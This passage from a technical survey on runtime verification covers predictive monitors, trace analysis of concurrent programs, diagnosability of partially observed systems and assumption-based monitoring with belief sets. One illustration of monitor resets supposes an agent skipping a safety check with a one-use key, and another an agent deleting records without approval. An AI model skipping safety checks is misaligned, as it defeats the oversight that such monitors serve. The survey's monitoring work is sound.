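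Whether a model extracted from code is an over-approximation depends on details such as exceptions, code loaded at run time and other threads that write to the same log. A model written during design usually is not an over-approximation. Ferrando and colleagues reuse a design model of a robot, written in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a language that describes a system by the events it may perform. They assume that the model describes correct behaviour, so the model leaves out malfunctions. Their tool therefore first checks each event against the model and rejects the run at the first event that does not fit. Only runs that pass this check reach the predictive monitor. A rejection means that the model can no longer be used to predict the rest of the run, not that the run has violated the temporal requirement.

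Ferrando and colleagues' robot is a rover that measures radiation in a simulated nuclear waste store and must turn back when a reading is too high. After such a reading, the model allows the rover only to return and abort, so the monitor gives the verdict false, meaning that the rover can no longer complete its mission. If the rover drives on anyway, the tool rejects its next move, but the monitor has already given its verdict, and the rover might still complete the mission. Ferrando and colleagues therefore describe the monitor's predictions as conditional on the model and say that these predictions do not cover unmodelled failures.

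### Measured gains and costs

Ferrando and colleagues tested the tool in 27 runs with three requirements: the rover completes its mission, it visits all five waypoints, and every dangerous reading eventually leads to an abort. They counted the events between the monitor's verdict and the event that made the same conclusion explicit in the log. After a red reading, the monitor ruled out completion at event 9 and predicted the abort at event 10, one event before it happened. On a normal run, the monitor gave its verdict on the waypoint requirement at event 17, eight events before the mission ended, but gave its verdict on completion only at event 25, when the rover completed the mission.

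The model contributes little or nothing to the largest of these gains, eight events. The coverage requirement holds as soon as the rover has moved to all five waypoints, whatever it does afterwards, so an ordinary three-valued monitor would also output true at that point. The eight events are those between the verdict and the end of the mission. For the runs that end in an abort, the count understates the benefit, because an ordinary monitor would never reach the verdicts that the model makes possible. Without a model, no prefix can rule out that the rover will complete its mission later, and the abort requirement has the same form as "every request is eventually acknowledged", which is not monitorable.

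A second experiment used artificial models in which one event fixes the outcome and a sequence of T forced events follows before the outcome shows. The verdict came T + 1 events early in all 96 configurations, for example 21 events early with T = 20. This follows from the definition, so the experiment is mainly a check that the implementation works. How often real programs commit themselves so far in advance is a separate matter. (The next section takes up the stricter condition that every fault can be foretold.)

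On the rover, monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event on average, of which the check against the CSP model took 0.19. The coverage requirement, whose automata are the largest, took 4.84 milliseconds per event, against about a third of a millisecond for each of the other two. Costs rose steeply on artificial models with many transitions between their states:

| States in the model | Preparation, once | Check against the model, per event | Prediction, per event |
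|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 0.3 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 0.6 ms | 65 ms |
| 200 | 390–397 s | 1 ms | 702–757 ms |

The length of the run made almost no difference. With 200 states, the monitor falls behind if the system emits more than about 1.4 events per second, and a verdict that should come 21 events early may then arrive too late to use. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their prototype rather than to the method, which is plausible because a monitor compiled in advance needs only one table lookup per event. But compiling it takes time and memory, and 200 states is small for a model of a program.

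One response is to avoid automata and instead rewrite the formula after each event into a requirement on the rest of the run. This is called progression. For example, (¬delete) W approve becomes "true" after *approve* and stays the same after *plan*. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that may include arithmetic. In its experiments, progression often produced a verdict where the automata constructions did not terminate. "Anticipatory" in the title is weaker than "predictive". *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues) defines anticipation as giving a verdict as soon as it is inevitable. The ordinary three-valued monitor already does this for all conceivable continuations, while a predictive monitor considers only the continuations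 in a model.

Other work changes what the model describes. *Predictive runtime verification of timed properties* (Pinisetty, Jéron and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to requirements about time. For systems such as robots, *Bridging the gap between single- and multi-model predictive runtime verification* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate model for each component, either centrally or compositionally. Separate models are attractive because a single joint model can be much larger. Two independent components with 50 states each have up to 2,500 joint states, far more than the largest model in the table. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) forecasts future behaviour statistically and attaches a probability to the result. A later section discusses the related topic of models learned from data.

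### The other meaning of "predictive"

In research on concurrent programs, "predictive" monitoring instead refers to predictive trace analysis, which takes the log of one run and searches for a different order of the same events in which a bug appears. This is useful because a program with several threads can behave differently depending on the order in which its threads run, so a test may succeed even though another order would have exposed a bug. *Online Efficient Predictive Safety Analysis of Multithreaded Programs*, by Sen, Roşu and Agha, describes the technique as predicting safety violations from successful executions.

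*Predictive Monitoring with Strong Trace Prefixes* (Ang and Mathur, 2024) gives an example with two threads and a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. Thread 1 writes to a variable x, then acquires and releases the lock. Thread 2 then acquires and releases the same lock and writes to x. The lock operations separate the two writes in this log, but thread 2 could have used the lock first. In that case, thread 2 would acquire and release the lock, thread 1 would write to x, and thread 2 would write to x immediately afterward. The two adjacent writes are a data race.

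The search covers only what Ang and Mathur call correct reorderings. These may stop a thread early, but they keep the order of events within each thread, never let two threads hold a lock at once, and ensure that each read still gets its value from the same write. Any program that can produce the original log can also produce these reorderings, so a bug found in one of them is real. Searching all of them is intractable in general, even for data races. A standard shortcut considers only orders reached by swapping neighbouring independent events. It treats operations on the same lock as dependent, so it cannot move thread 2's use of the lock ahead of thread 1's, and it misses the race in the example. Ang and Mathur also let the analysis drop thread 1's later use of the lock, which exposes the race using essentially the same time and memory.

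A predictive LTL monitor needs a model of the program and outputs false only if all continuations of the current run violate the requirement. Predictive trace analysis needs only the rules for threads and locks, and it reports a bug if at least one reordering of the run contains one, even if the run itself had none. Ang and Mathur, in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages*, also apply predictive trace analysis to temporal specifications such as LTL, so the type of requirement does not distinguish the two methods. Meredith and Rosu (2010) show in *Runtime Verification with the RV System* that a single tool can offer both trace analysis and ordinary monitoring.

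A monitor whose input channel reorders messages must also consider several possible orders of one log. Only one of those orders occurred, and the monitor cannot determine which, so a violation in one of them does not prove that the run violated the property.

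## Diagnosability and predictability of partially observed systems

Most of the monitors described so far read every event of a run. In fault diagnosis, the log usually doesn't record the fault itself, so one has to infer it from what the system does afterwards. Control engineers developed a theory of such inferences in the 1990s. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace it to two companies. Ford wanted to diagnose faults on board its vehicles, and Johnson Controls wanted to find them in heating and ventilation systems, whose broken parts are hard to reach. Both kinds of system had few sensors, so the diagnosis had to rely on a model.

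The theory models the system, called the plant, as a finite automaton whose transitions carry events. Observable events appear in the log, and the projection π erases the unobservable ones. If the run is *save, ok, disconnect, save, ok* and *disconnect* is unobservable, the log reads *save, ok, save, ok*, with no gap where the missing event was. Bollig uses a different convention, in which a step without visible content still leaves an empty entry, so an observer who counts steps can notice a fault that the projection would hide.

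A model for diagnosis has to describe what the plant does after a fault. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995), which founded the theory, models a heating system whose valve can stick open or closed and whose pump can fail on or off. It builds an automaton for each component, combines them, and turns the readings of a flow sensor and a pressure sensor into observable events. Unlike the rover model in the previous section, which left out malfunctions, a diagnosis model can identify faults, but only those its builders anticipated.

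### Diagnosability

Suppose an agent stores its work through a tool. The agent logs *save*, and the tool replies *ok*. At some point the tool may lose its connection to the disk, an unobservable event called *disconnect*. The tool then puts the next save into a buffer and still replies *ok*. The buffer holds only one save, so every later attempt returns *error*. The plant has six states.

| State | Situation | Possible next events |
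|---|---|---|
| 0 | connected, ready | *save* → 1, *disconnect* → 2 |
| 1 | connected, saving | *ok* → 0 |
| 2 | disconnected, buffer empty | *save* → 3 |
| 3 | disconnected, saving to the buffer | *ok* → 4 |
| 4 | disconnected, buffer full | *save* → 5 |
| 5 | disconnected, saving to the full buffer | *error* → 4 |

A second version of the tool has one extra transition, *ok* → 4 in state 5, because it may also overwrite the old data and reply *ok* when the buffer is full.

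A fault f is diagnosable if one can infer every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of later events. Formally, there must be a number n such that, for every run s containing f and every continuation t of s with at least n events, every run ω of the plant with π(ω) = π(st) also contains f.

In the first version, *disconnect* is diagnosable with n = 4. The four events after it are *save, ok, save, error*, and a connected tool never returns *error*. Three events are not enough, because *save, ok, save* also occurs while the tool is connected. In the second version, the tool may disconnect and then reply *ok* to every save. This run has the same log as one in which nothing goes wrong, so *disconnect* is not diagnosable for any n.

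Diagnosability also lets an observer rule out past faults. Bollig calls a system negatively diagnosable with delay D if, on every fault-free run, the observer can infer after the first D steps that no fault had occurred up to D steps ago. For a single observer, this is equivalent to diagnosability with the same D. In the example, the agent can't tell from any log that the tool is connected now, since it may have disconnected after the last event. But if it had disconnected before the previous save, the latest save would have returned *error*. The agent can therefore treat a save as on disk once the next one has returned *ok*.

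### The diagnoser

Sampath and colleagues tested diagnosability by building a second automaton, the diagnoser, which reads only the log. They label each plant state N if the run so far is fault-free and F if it contains the fault. Each state of the diagnoser is the set of all labelled plant states compatible with the log. If every label in the set is F, the diagnoser reports the fault. Bollig describes a diagnoser more abstractly, as a function from logs to alarms that detects every fault within D steps and never raises a false alarm. He proves that such a function exists if and only if the fault is diagnosable with delay D.

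For the storage tool, the diagnoser starts in {0N, 2F}, because the tool may disconnect before the first save. The log *save, ok* leads to {0N, 2F, 4F}, and another *save* leads to {1N, 3F, 5F}. If *error* follows, only 4F is left and the fault is certain. If *ok* follows, the diagnoser returns to {0N, 2F, 4F}.

Both versions of the tool give the diagnoser this cycle between two sets with mixed labels, so diagnosability depends on whether a single faulty run of the plant can follow the cycle forever. In the first version it cannot, because *ok* cannot occur in state 5. The label F persists in the sets only because a new disconnection is always possible. In the second version, the plant can alternate forever between states 4 and 5 while the log repeats *save, ok*. Sampath and colleagues call such a cycle indeterminate, and a fault is diagnosable if and only if the diagnoser has no indeterminate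 cycle.

The diagnoser needs only one table lookup per observable event when it runs as a monitor. Building it to test diagnosability can take time exponential in the number of plant states, because it tracks sets of those states. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) and, independently, Yoo and Lafortune (2002) give tests that avoid building the diagnoser.

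### The twin-plant test

A fault is not diagnosable if two runs produce the same log, one without the fault and the other continuing for arbitrarily long after it. A test for diagnosability can search for such a pair directly, without computing everything compatible with a log.

1. Take two copies of the plant. The first may perform only fault-free runs. The second may perform any run and records whether the fault has occurred.
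2. Start both in the initial state. An observable event can occur only if both copies perform it together. An unobservable event moves one copy and leaves the other where it is.
3. Search the reachable pairs for a cycle in which the second copy has already had the fault. The fault is diagnosable exactly if there is no such cycle.

For the storage tool, the first copy uses only states 0 and 1, so there are at most 12 pairs. Only six are reachable.

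| Pair (fault-free copy, full copy) | First version | With overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | *save* → (1, 1), *disconnect* → (0, 2) | the same |
| (1, 1) | *ok* → (0, 0) | the same |
| (0, 2) | *save* → (1, 3) | the same |
| (1, 3) | *ok* → (0, 4) | the same |
| (0, 4) | *save* → (1, 5) | the same |
| (1, 5) | no common event | *ok* → (0, 4) |

In the first version, the search stops at (1, 5), because the connected copy can only perform *ok* and the disconnected one only *error*. The two copies can match for at most three events after the fault, so the fourth event reveals the fault. In the second version, (0, 4) and (1, 5) form a cycle, and following it gives the two indistinguishable runs.

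The test also shows that if every fault in a finite plant is eventually detected, a single bound n on the delay covers all faults, and this bound is at most quadratic in the number of states. If two runs could look alike for more steps after the fault than there are pairs of states, some pair would repeat, and the plant could go around that cycle forever without revealing the fault. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) reports that diagnosability within K steps and a second common definition of diagnosability agree on finite automata but not on labelled Petri nets, which can have infinitely many states.

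*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) also notes that the size of the twin plant is only quadratic in the size of the plant. However, a plant of 20 two-state components can have about a million states, which gives far too many pairs to list. Rintanen and Grastien, in *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, therefore translate the search for the pair of runs into a logical formula and use a satisfiability solver on it. *Distributed Diagnosability Analysis with Petri Nets* (2015) instead builds the twin plant from two copies of a Petri net, which represents independent components without listing their joint states. A model checker then searches for an infinite run that contains the fault.

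### Plants that stop or fall silent

The twin-plant test assumes that the plant never stops and never performs unobservable events forever. Suppose that a disconnection crashes the tool, so that no event follows, and that a working tool may perform unobservable maintenance forever. The crashed run cannot continue for even one event, so the definition holds trivially with n = 1 and the fault counts as diagnosable. But the twin plant contains a cycle in which the working copy repeats its maintenance while the crashed copy stays still, so the test wrongly reports that the fault is not diagnosable.

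Moreira, Jesus and Basilio (2011) claimed that their version of the test needs neither assumption. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, refutes this with a counterexample that has such a dead state and such an unobservable loop. Moreira, Jesus and Basilio also suggested adding an unobservable loop to every dead state so that the plant never stops, but Zhang shows that this can change whether the fault is diagnosable. In the example with the crash, the fault is no longer diagnosable because the added loop lets the faulty run continue for any number of unobservable steps.

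An operator would prefer this second answer, since the log never shows any sign of the crash. The fault is diagnosable under the original definition only because that definition excludes runs that stop. Zhang points to an older, stricter definition by Qiu and Kumar that also covers these runs. Under that definition, adding the loops is harmless. For agent sessions, repeating an observable *ended* forever also keeps the plant running, but this is correct only if the log records the end of every session. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) develops tests from a different product of two copies, which needs neither assumption.

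Zhang's other correction concerns plants with several observers, each with its own partial log. A fault is codiagnosable if at least one observer can always infer it within a bound. Moreira and colleagues described their test for this as polynomial, but Zhang notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. The test adds one copy of the plant per observer, so its running time is polynomial for any fixed number of observers but exponential in that number.

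With several observers, inferring a fault and inferring its absence are no longer equivalent. Suppose the storage tool sends each error message to one of two logs, and a different monitor reads each log. After a disconnection, the monitor that receives the error can report the fault. If no fault occurs, neither monitor can ever rule out a fault, because the error may have gone to the other log. Bollig uses a system with this structure to show that the two notions differ.

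### Predicting a fault

Diagnosis comes after the fault, which may be too late. Genc and Lafortune, in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* (2009), require that the observer can predict every fault from the log before it occurs. A fault f is predictable if there is a number n such that every run ending in f has a fault-free prefix t such that, for every fault-free run u with π(u) = π(t), every continuation of u with at least n events contains f.

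A variant of the twin plant tests predictability. Both copies are now fault-free, and the fault is predictable exactly if there is no reachable pair of states in which the first copy can perform the fault next while the second can avoid it forever. In the storage example, the initial pair (0, 0) is such a pair, because the tool can disconnect immediately or keep working indefinitely. Both copies have followed the same run to this pair, so recording more events would not help. In general, even a complete log is not enough to predict a fault with certainty if the system can still avoid the fault just before it happens.

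A plant's fault is therefore predictable only if it becomes inevitable before it occurs. If the tool can disconnect only after an observable *warn*, and always disconnects after one, the fault is predictable. If the tool sometimes recovers after a warning, the fault is not predictable, although the warning may still be useful statistically. The violations of the script in the previous section are also predictable, because *lock* always leads to an unapproved deletion. In general, faults are predictable exactly when a predictive monitor reaches its verdict before every fault.

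How much notice the observer should get is a separate choice. Bollig compares three conditions for a notice of D steps. Under the first, whenever a fault is exactly D steps away, the observer must know this. Under the second, whenever a fault will occur within D steps, the observer must know this. The third requires only that the observer know, D steps ahead, that a fault will occur at some time. Each of the other two implies the third, but under the third alone an operator may not know how soon to act. For finite-state systems, one can check all three in polynomial time if the input represents D with D symbols. *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (2013) studies predictability in models with clocks.

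### From single faults to patterns

A fault is often a sequence of events rather than a single event. For example, deleting records is a violation only if no approval has come before it. Jéron, Marchand and colleagues therefore diagnose patterns of events in *Supervision patterns in discrete-event systems diagnosis* and predict them in *Predictability of sequence patterns in discrete event systems*. A pattern is an automaton that reads all events of the plant, observable or not, and never leaves its final states once it reaches them. The pattern runs in parallel with the plant, and the label changes from N to F when the pattern reaches a final state. The diagnoser and the twin-plant test then work as before on the combined automaton.

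The three-state monitor for (¬delete) W approve is such a pattern if its false state is final. If people give approvals in a chat that the log does not cover, the runs *approve, delete* and *delete* have the same log, and a violation is not diagnosable if the sessions also continue in the same way. The violation becomes diagnosable if the agent's software issues an observable receipt within five events after every approved deletion and never after any other, because the receipt will then be missing. A later section covers which events a log should contain.

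Patterns of this kind cover violations that show in a finite prefix of the full run. For other temporal formulas, one can place the violation at the point after which the plant can no longer satisfy the formula. For example, if the tool can never reconnect, "the agent's work reaches the disk infinitely often" can no longer hold once the tool disconnects, although no finite prefix violates it when the model is ignored. Every violating run has such a point if and only if the formula is a safety property relative to the model.

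*Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) lets an engineer specify the condition to diagnose and the permitted delay, which may have a fixed bound or only be required to be finite. It proves that a diagnoser meeting the specification exists if and only if the condition is diagnosable in the corresponding sense. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) uses LTL for plants with unreliable sensors.

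### How diagnosability differs from monitorability

Diagnosability and monitorability both concern what can be determined from a log and a model. To compare them, we monitor the requirement F disconnect, for which the verdict true means that the run contains a disconnection. Bollig extends monitorability to partial observation by requiring that, after every log the plant can produce, some possible continuation leads to a verdict. The following table compares five versions of the storage tool.

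| Behaviour of the tool | Foretold before it happens | Found within a bound | Found eventually | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always warns before disconnecting | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| returns *error* whenever the buffer is full | no | yes | yes | yes |
| may overwrite, but not forever | no | no | yes | yes |
| may overwrite forever | no | no | no | yes |
| always overwrites | no | no | no | no |

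In the fourth row, F disconnect is monitorable but not diagnosable. After any log, the tool may disconnect, fill its buffer and return *error*, so a verdict always remains possible, which is all monitorability requires. Diagnosability requires a verdict on every continuation of every faulty run, and this fails because the tool may also disconnect and overwrite forever. The monitor then stays at unknown while the agent loses all its later work.

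Conversely, diagnosability implies monitorability. If some run compatible with a given log contains a fault, now or later, the log can be continued along that run until n events after the fault, when diagnosability guarantees the verdict true. If no compatible run ever contains a fault, the verdict is already false. A predictable fault is also diagnosable in any plant that meets the two assumptions of the twin-plant test, because once the log proves that the fault will occur within n events, the fault must have occurred by the time the log has n more entries.

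The older notion of relative co-safety is a closer match. F disconnect is a co-safety property relative to the model, with logs in place of prefixes, if every faulty run has a log that proves the verdict true. Any diagnosable fault meets this condition, and the converse also holds in a finite plant whose infinite paths all count as runs. If a log in such a plant proves that a fault has occurred or will occur, a run that can no longer avoid the fault must reach it before repeating a state. A few more log entries therefore prove that the fault has occurred, and the argument about repeated pairs gives a common bound for all runs.

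An assumption about infinite behaviour can break this equivalence. The third row of the table is the fourth row with the added assumption that the tool does not overwrite forever. Every disconnection is then eventually detected, but the delay has no upper bound, so F disconnect is co-safe relative to the model but still not diagnosable. One of Bollig's example systems has this form.

Probabilities can provide an approximate deadline. If each save to a full buffer in the fourth row overwrites old data with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns *error*, the probability that a disconnection stays hidden through 44 such saves is below one percent. Lafortune and colleagues credit Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005) with the corresponding theory, in which a fault can count as diagnosable if the probability of missing it tends to zero.

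An engineer can also make the fault diagnosable by changing the plant. For example, forbidding the tool to overwrite turns the fourth row into the second. Control theorists call this active diagnosis, and *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) studies both it and prediction for plants composed of modules. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) instead allows observable events to reach the observer after a delay.

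In the last row, no log reveals a disconnection. Security researchers call this property opacity and want it when the hidden event is a secret. Opacity is stronger than a failure of diagnosability, which needs only one faulty run that stays hidden. It is also harder to check, because one must show that every run with the secret has a counterpart without it, whereas a single pair of runs is enough to refute diagnosability. Bollig proves that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete. Bollig's procedure for monitorability also has to consider all runs compatible with a log at once, and it can track exponentially many sets of states. The known test for diagnosability therefore takes much less computation than this procedure, even though diagnosability is a stronger guarantee than monitorability.

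## Monitors that track every state the system may be in

The diagnoser for the storage tool keeps a set of all the states the tool could be in, but it reports only whether a disconnection has occurred. Assumption-based runtime verification uses the same kind of set, called a belief set, to give verdicts on any LTL formula, including formulas about variables that never appear in the log. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta outline the original method, which handles systems with finitely many states, and extend it to systems with numerical variables such as temperatures. Their tool, NuRV, extends the model checker nuXmv.

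### Inputs and verdicts

The engineer supplies a formula φ, a model of the system and a list of the variables that the monitor can observe.

The formula may refer to the past as well as the future. Y p (previous) holds if p held one step earlier. O p (once) holds if p holds now or held earlier. p S q (since) holds if q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step since. For example, G(delete → O approve) requires every deletion to have an approval at the same step or earlier.

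The model is a fair transition system, which consists of variables, a condition on their initial values, a relation that determines which values may follow which, and fairness conditions, each of which must hold infinitely often. A path that meets all of these is a fair path, and the assumption A is the set of fair paths. Fairness conditions can express, for example, that the storage tool does not keep overwriting data forever.

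The monitor receives an entry at every step, as in Bollig's convention, but the entry may be incomplete. In the finite-state version, an entry can be any condition on the observable variables. For example, it may give the value of p but not of q, or it may record only that a step has passed.

A fair path is compatible with the log if it agrees with every entry. The verdict is

- out-of-model if no fair path is compatible with the log;
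- true if some fair path is compatible with the log and all such paths satisfy φ;
- false if some fair path is compatible with the log and none of them satisfies φ;
- unknown otherwise.

### The algorithm

The monitor keeps two belief sets, one for runs that satisfy φ and one for runs that violate it.

1. Translate φ into a transition system whose fair paths are the traces that satisfy it. Additional Boolean variables record the relevant past and guess the relevant future. For p U q, one variable x guesses whether p U q will hold at the next step. The formula holds now if q holds, or if p and x both hold. A fairness condition excludes paths on which x stays true forever but q never holds. The system for ¬φ differs only in its initial condition.
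2. Combine each of the two systems with the model. The initial states of the two combinations are the first belief sets, B(φ) and B(¬φ).
3. When the first entry arrives, remove all states that contradict it. For each later entry, replace both sets with the sets of all possible successors, then remove the states that contradict the entry.
4. Remove every state from which no fair path starts. With finitely many states, the monitor can compute the list of such states once, in advance.
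5. Read the verdict from the table.

| B(φ) | B(¬φ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| not empty | not empty | unknown |
| not empty | empty | true |
| empty | not empty | false |
| empty | empty | out-of-model |

The two combinations are the products in Leucker's construction, and this monitor makes them deterministic as it runs. The finite-state version stores each belief set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that can represent a very large set of true/false assignments compactly. A finite system has finitely many belief sets, so the memory and the time per entry do not grow with the length of the log.

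### A hidden fault in a heater

Cimatti and colleagues illustrate the method with a water heater. The monitor can observe the temperature and the command that switches the heater on. It cannot observe whether the heater is heating or whether it has a fault. The model contains the following rules:

- The temperature starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 100.
- While the heater is heating, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step. Once it reaches 100, it stays there.
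- While the heater is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step. Once it reaches 0, it stays there.
- A sound heater that is heating continues to do so, and one that is off starts heating one step after a command.
- A fault is permanent, and the heater is off from the step after the fault appears.

The requirement, G(command → F hot), is that the temperature eventually reaches 100 after every command. It has the same form as "every request is eventually acknowledged", so without a model, no log would be enough to decide whether it holds.

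Suppose the readings are 0, 20 and 10, with a command at the first and third. The table shows the heater's part of each belief set and leaves out the guesses about the formula.

| Reading | B(φ) | B(¬φ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, command | heating and sound; off and sound | all four combinations | unknown |
| 20 | heating and sound | heating and sound; heating and faulty; off and faulty | unknown |
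| 10, command | empty | off and faulty | false |

At the first reading, B(φ) excludes every state with a faulty heater, because a faulty heater can never bring the water to 100 degrees. The temperature has risen by the second reading, so the heater was heating at the first. The third reading shows that it was off at the second. Only a fault can turn off a heater that is heating, and this takes one step, so the fault must have been present at the first reading. The water will therefore never reach 100 degrees, and the first command already violates the requirement.

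The same three readings also determine the verdict for a formula about the hidden variable. A monitor for G ¬fault would output false at the third reading, although no entry records a fault.

The model also lets the monitor detect some missed deadlines early. If the water must reach 100 degrees within seven steps of the first command and is still below 40 after four, the monitor can already return the verdict "false", because the temperature can rise by at most 60 degrees in the remaining three steps.

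### The out-of-model verdict

Suppose the fourth reading is 30. The only state left after the third reading was "off and faulty", and a heater that is off cannot warm the water. Both belief sets are now empty, and the verdict changes from false to out-of-model. It stays there, since an empty set has no successors. A verdict of true or false is therefore permanent only as long as the log continues to fit the model. After an out-of-model verdict, the earlier false no longer has any support, because it relied on a model that turned out to be wrong. (A later section discusses what to do next.)

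If φ is "true", the monitor only checks whether the log fits the model. It outputs true as long as the log fits and out-of-model at the first entry that does not.

If a monitor never gives an out-of-model verdict, that is only weak evidence that the model is right. Some assumptions concern only what happens in the long run, and no finite log can contradict them. For example, the storage tool would violate the fairness condition if it overwrote data forever, but an error message could still follow any finite log, so the verdict would never become out-of-model. A mistake about hidden variables can also go unnoticed if it doesn't affect the observable ones.

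### Resets

Once an ordinary monitor outputs false, its verdict stays false, even if an operator repairs the fault and the system continues to run. A reset makes the monitor evaluate φ from the current position instead of the first one, while keeping its information about the system's state.

Suppose an agent can skip a safety check with a key that works only once, and the requirement is that it never skips a check, G ¬skip. The first skip makes the verdict false. If the operator resets the monitor at the next entry and the agent does not skip a check at that entry, the verdict is immediately true, because the key no longer works. A monitor restarted from scratch would output unknown, because it would have no record that the agent had used the key. If the agent does skip a second check, the verdict is out-of-model.

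To reset, the monitor takes the union of B(φ) and B(¬φ). Every run that fits the log either satisfies or violates φ from the old position, so the union contains every state compatible with the log and no longer depends on φ's old truth value. The monitor then computes the successors of the union as usual and splits them by whether φ holds at the new position. The variables that record the past keep their values, so an approval before the reset still counts for O approve. A reset does not help after an out-of-model verdict, because both sets are then empty and so is their union.

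An engineer can also reset the monitor at every step. If φ refers only to the past and the monitor observes everything, the verdict is then always true or false, depending on whether φ holds at the current position. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues call this recurrent monitoring in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*. It suits requirements such as "the robot is not too close to an object", where the operator wants an alarm for every violation, not only the first. If φ depends on at most the next k steps, a monitor can give the verdict for each position k steps late. With unbounded operators such as F, tracking every earlier position can take memory that grows with the log. Resetting at every step avoids this growth by abandoning the earlier positions, but the monitor will then often output unknown.

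### Tests with finite-state models

The developers of NuRV tested the finite-state version on a standard collection of 55 LTL patterns from practical specifications. For each pattern, they compared a monitor without a model to one that assumed that a proposition s becomes true at most twice. Eight patterns were monitorable only with the assumption. One of them is "every p is eventually followed by s". Under the assumption, a p that comes after the second period in which s holds violates this pattern. The developers also generated 500 random logs of 50 entries that satisfied the assumption. The assumption led to an earlier verdict on at least one log for fifteen patterns, but on more than 50 logs for only five of them. The assumption does not describe any particular system, so these counts are weak evidence of how much a realistic model would help.

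A second test used a model of an assembly line. Bottles pass through three positions, receive one ingredient at each of the first two, and must contain both when they reach the third. A hidden fault can make a filling operation fail. In one run, the fault occurred at step 4. The monitor with the model output false at step 6, while the bottle was still at the first position, and the monitor without the model did so at step 10. With the earlier verdict, the factory could avoid filling a bottle that it will have to discard. However, the developers found this run by having a model checker search for one on which only the monitor with the model had a verdict, so the run shows that such a gain is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs.

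### Numerical variables

A binary decision diagram cannot represent a set of real-valued temperatures, so for such systems Cimatti and colleagues store each belief set as a formula with arithmetic. After each entry, the monitor adds constraints that relate the new values to the old ones, then eliminates the old values from the formula. It then calls a model checker to find out whether any fair path starts in the belief set, because it can no longer compute in advance which states have a fair path.

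Calling the full model checker can be slow, so the monitor tries two faster checks first. It tests whether the formula has any solution, then searches for a fair path up to a certain length. If this search succeeds whenever a fair path exists, the monitor needs the full model checker at most twice per run. This is because a belief set becomes empty at most once, and only then can both faster checks be inconclusive.

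The fastest version keeps recent entries in one formula and computes a new belief set only occasionally. It took 0.9 seconds to process the three heater readings for both the requirement with a deadline and the one without. The optimised version that computes a belief set after every entry took 13 seconds. On longer random logs, the fastest version was about ten times as fast as the optimised version, which was about ten times as fast as a version that passes the whole log to the model checker each time.

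These times are far too long for a system that emits many events per second. Cimatti and colleagues have in mind systems that rarely send observations, such as planetary explorers. Two other limits are harder to remove. Eliminating old values can produce ever larger formulas, so memory use has no fixed bound. In some infinite-state systems, the only fair paths never settle into a repeating cycle. NuRV's searches cannot find such paths, so the monitor may fail to obtain an answer.

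### Earlier verdicts and hidden events in real time

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* extends the method to models with clocks and implements it using the verification tool UPPAAL. Two of its experiments measure the effect of the assumption.

In the first example, a system performs ten tasks in order, and each event follows the previous one after 50 to 100 time units. The tenth event must occur at most 675 time units after the first. The monitor with the model can often decide whether it will before the tenth event occurs. If the ninth event comes at most 575 time units after the first, the tenth will be in time, and if it comes after more than 625, the tenth will be late. The monitor without the model can give a verdict before the tenth event only if the deadline has already passed. In 1,000 random runs, the monitor with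 the model reached a verdict before the tenth event in 522 cases, and the one without it did so in 33.

In the second experiment, a monitor has to decide whether a hidden, permanent fault has occurred in a conveyor belt. Processing an item normally takes 8 to 10 time units, but with the fault it takes 7 to 9. The monitor observes when processing starts and stops and when the belt moves, but these times are accurate only to within two units. In 1,000 runs with a faulty belt, it detected the fault after two observations in 93 cases, and the slowest detection took 77 observations. Without the model, it could not have detected the fault from any number of observations.

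The delay varies because a faulty belt may behave like a sound one. If every item happened to take between 8 and 9 time units, the monitor would never detect the fault. In the terms of the previous section, the requirement G ¬fault is monitorable here, but the fault is not diagnosable.

### Missing inputs as unknowns in a formula

A monitor can also represent each missing value as a variable and calculate with it. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) does this for Lola, a language in which an engineer defines output streams by equations over input streams. The monitor collects these equations, the readings and any assumptions as constraints, and uses a solver to test whether an output could still be true and whether it could still be false.

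In one example, the total load of a processor over the last three steps must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing, but the load is known to lie between 1 and 5. The next three readings are 4, 5 and 7. To update the total, the monitor adds the newest load and subtracts the one from three steps earlier. A monitor that calculates with intervals computes a total between 10 and 14 after the third step. It then adds 7 and subtracts a number between 1 and 5, which gives a total between 12 and 20, so it cannot reach a verdict. The symbolic monitor represents the missing load as a variable a. Its total is a + 9 after the third step and a + 9 + 7 − a = 16 after the fourth, which proves a violation. The interval calculation fails because it treats the load it subtracts as unrelated to the load it added earlier.

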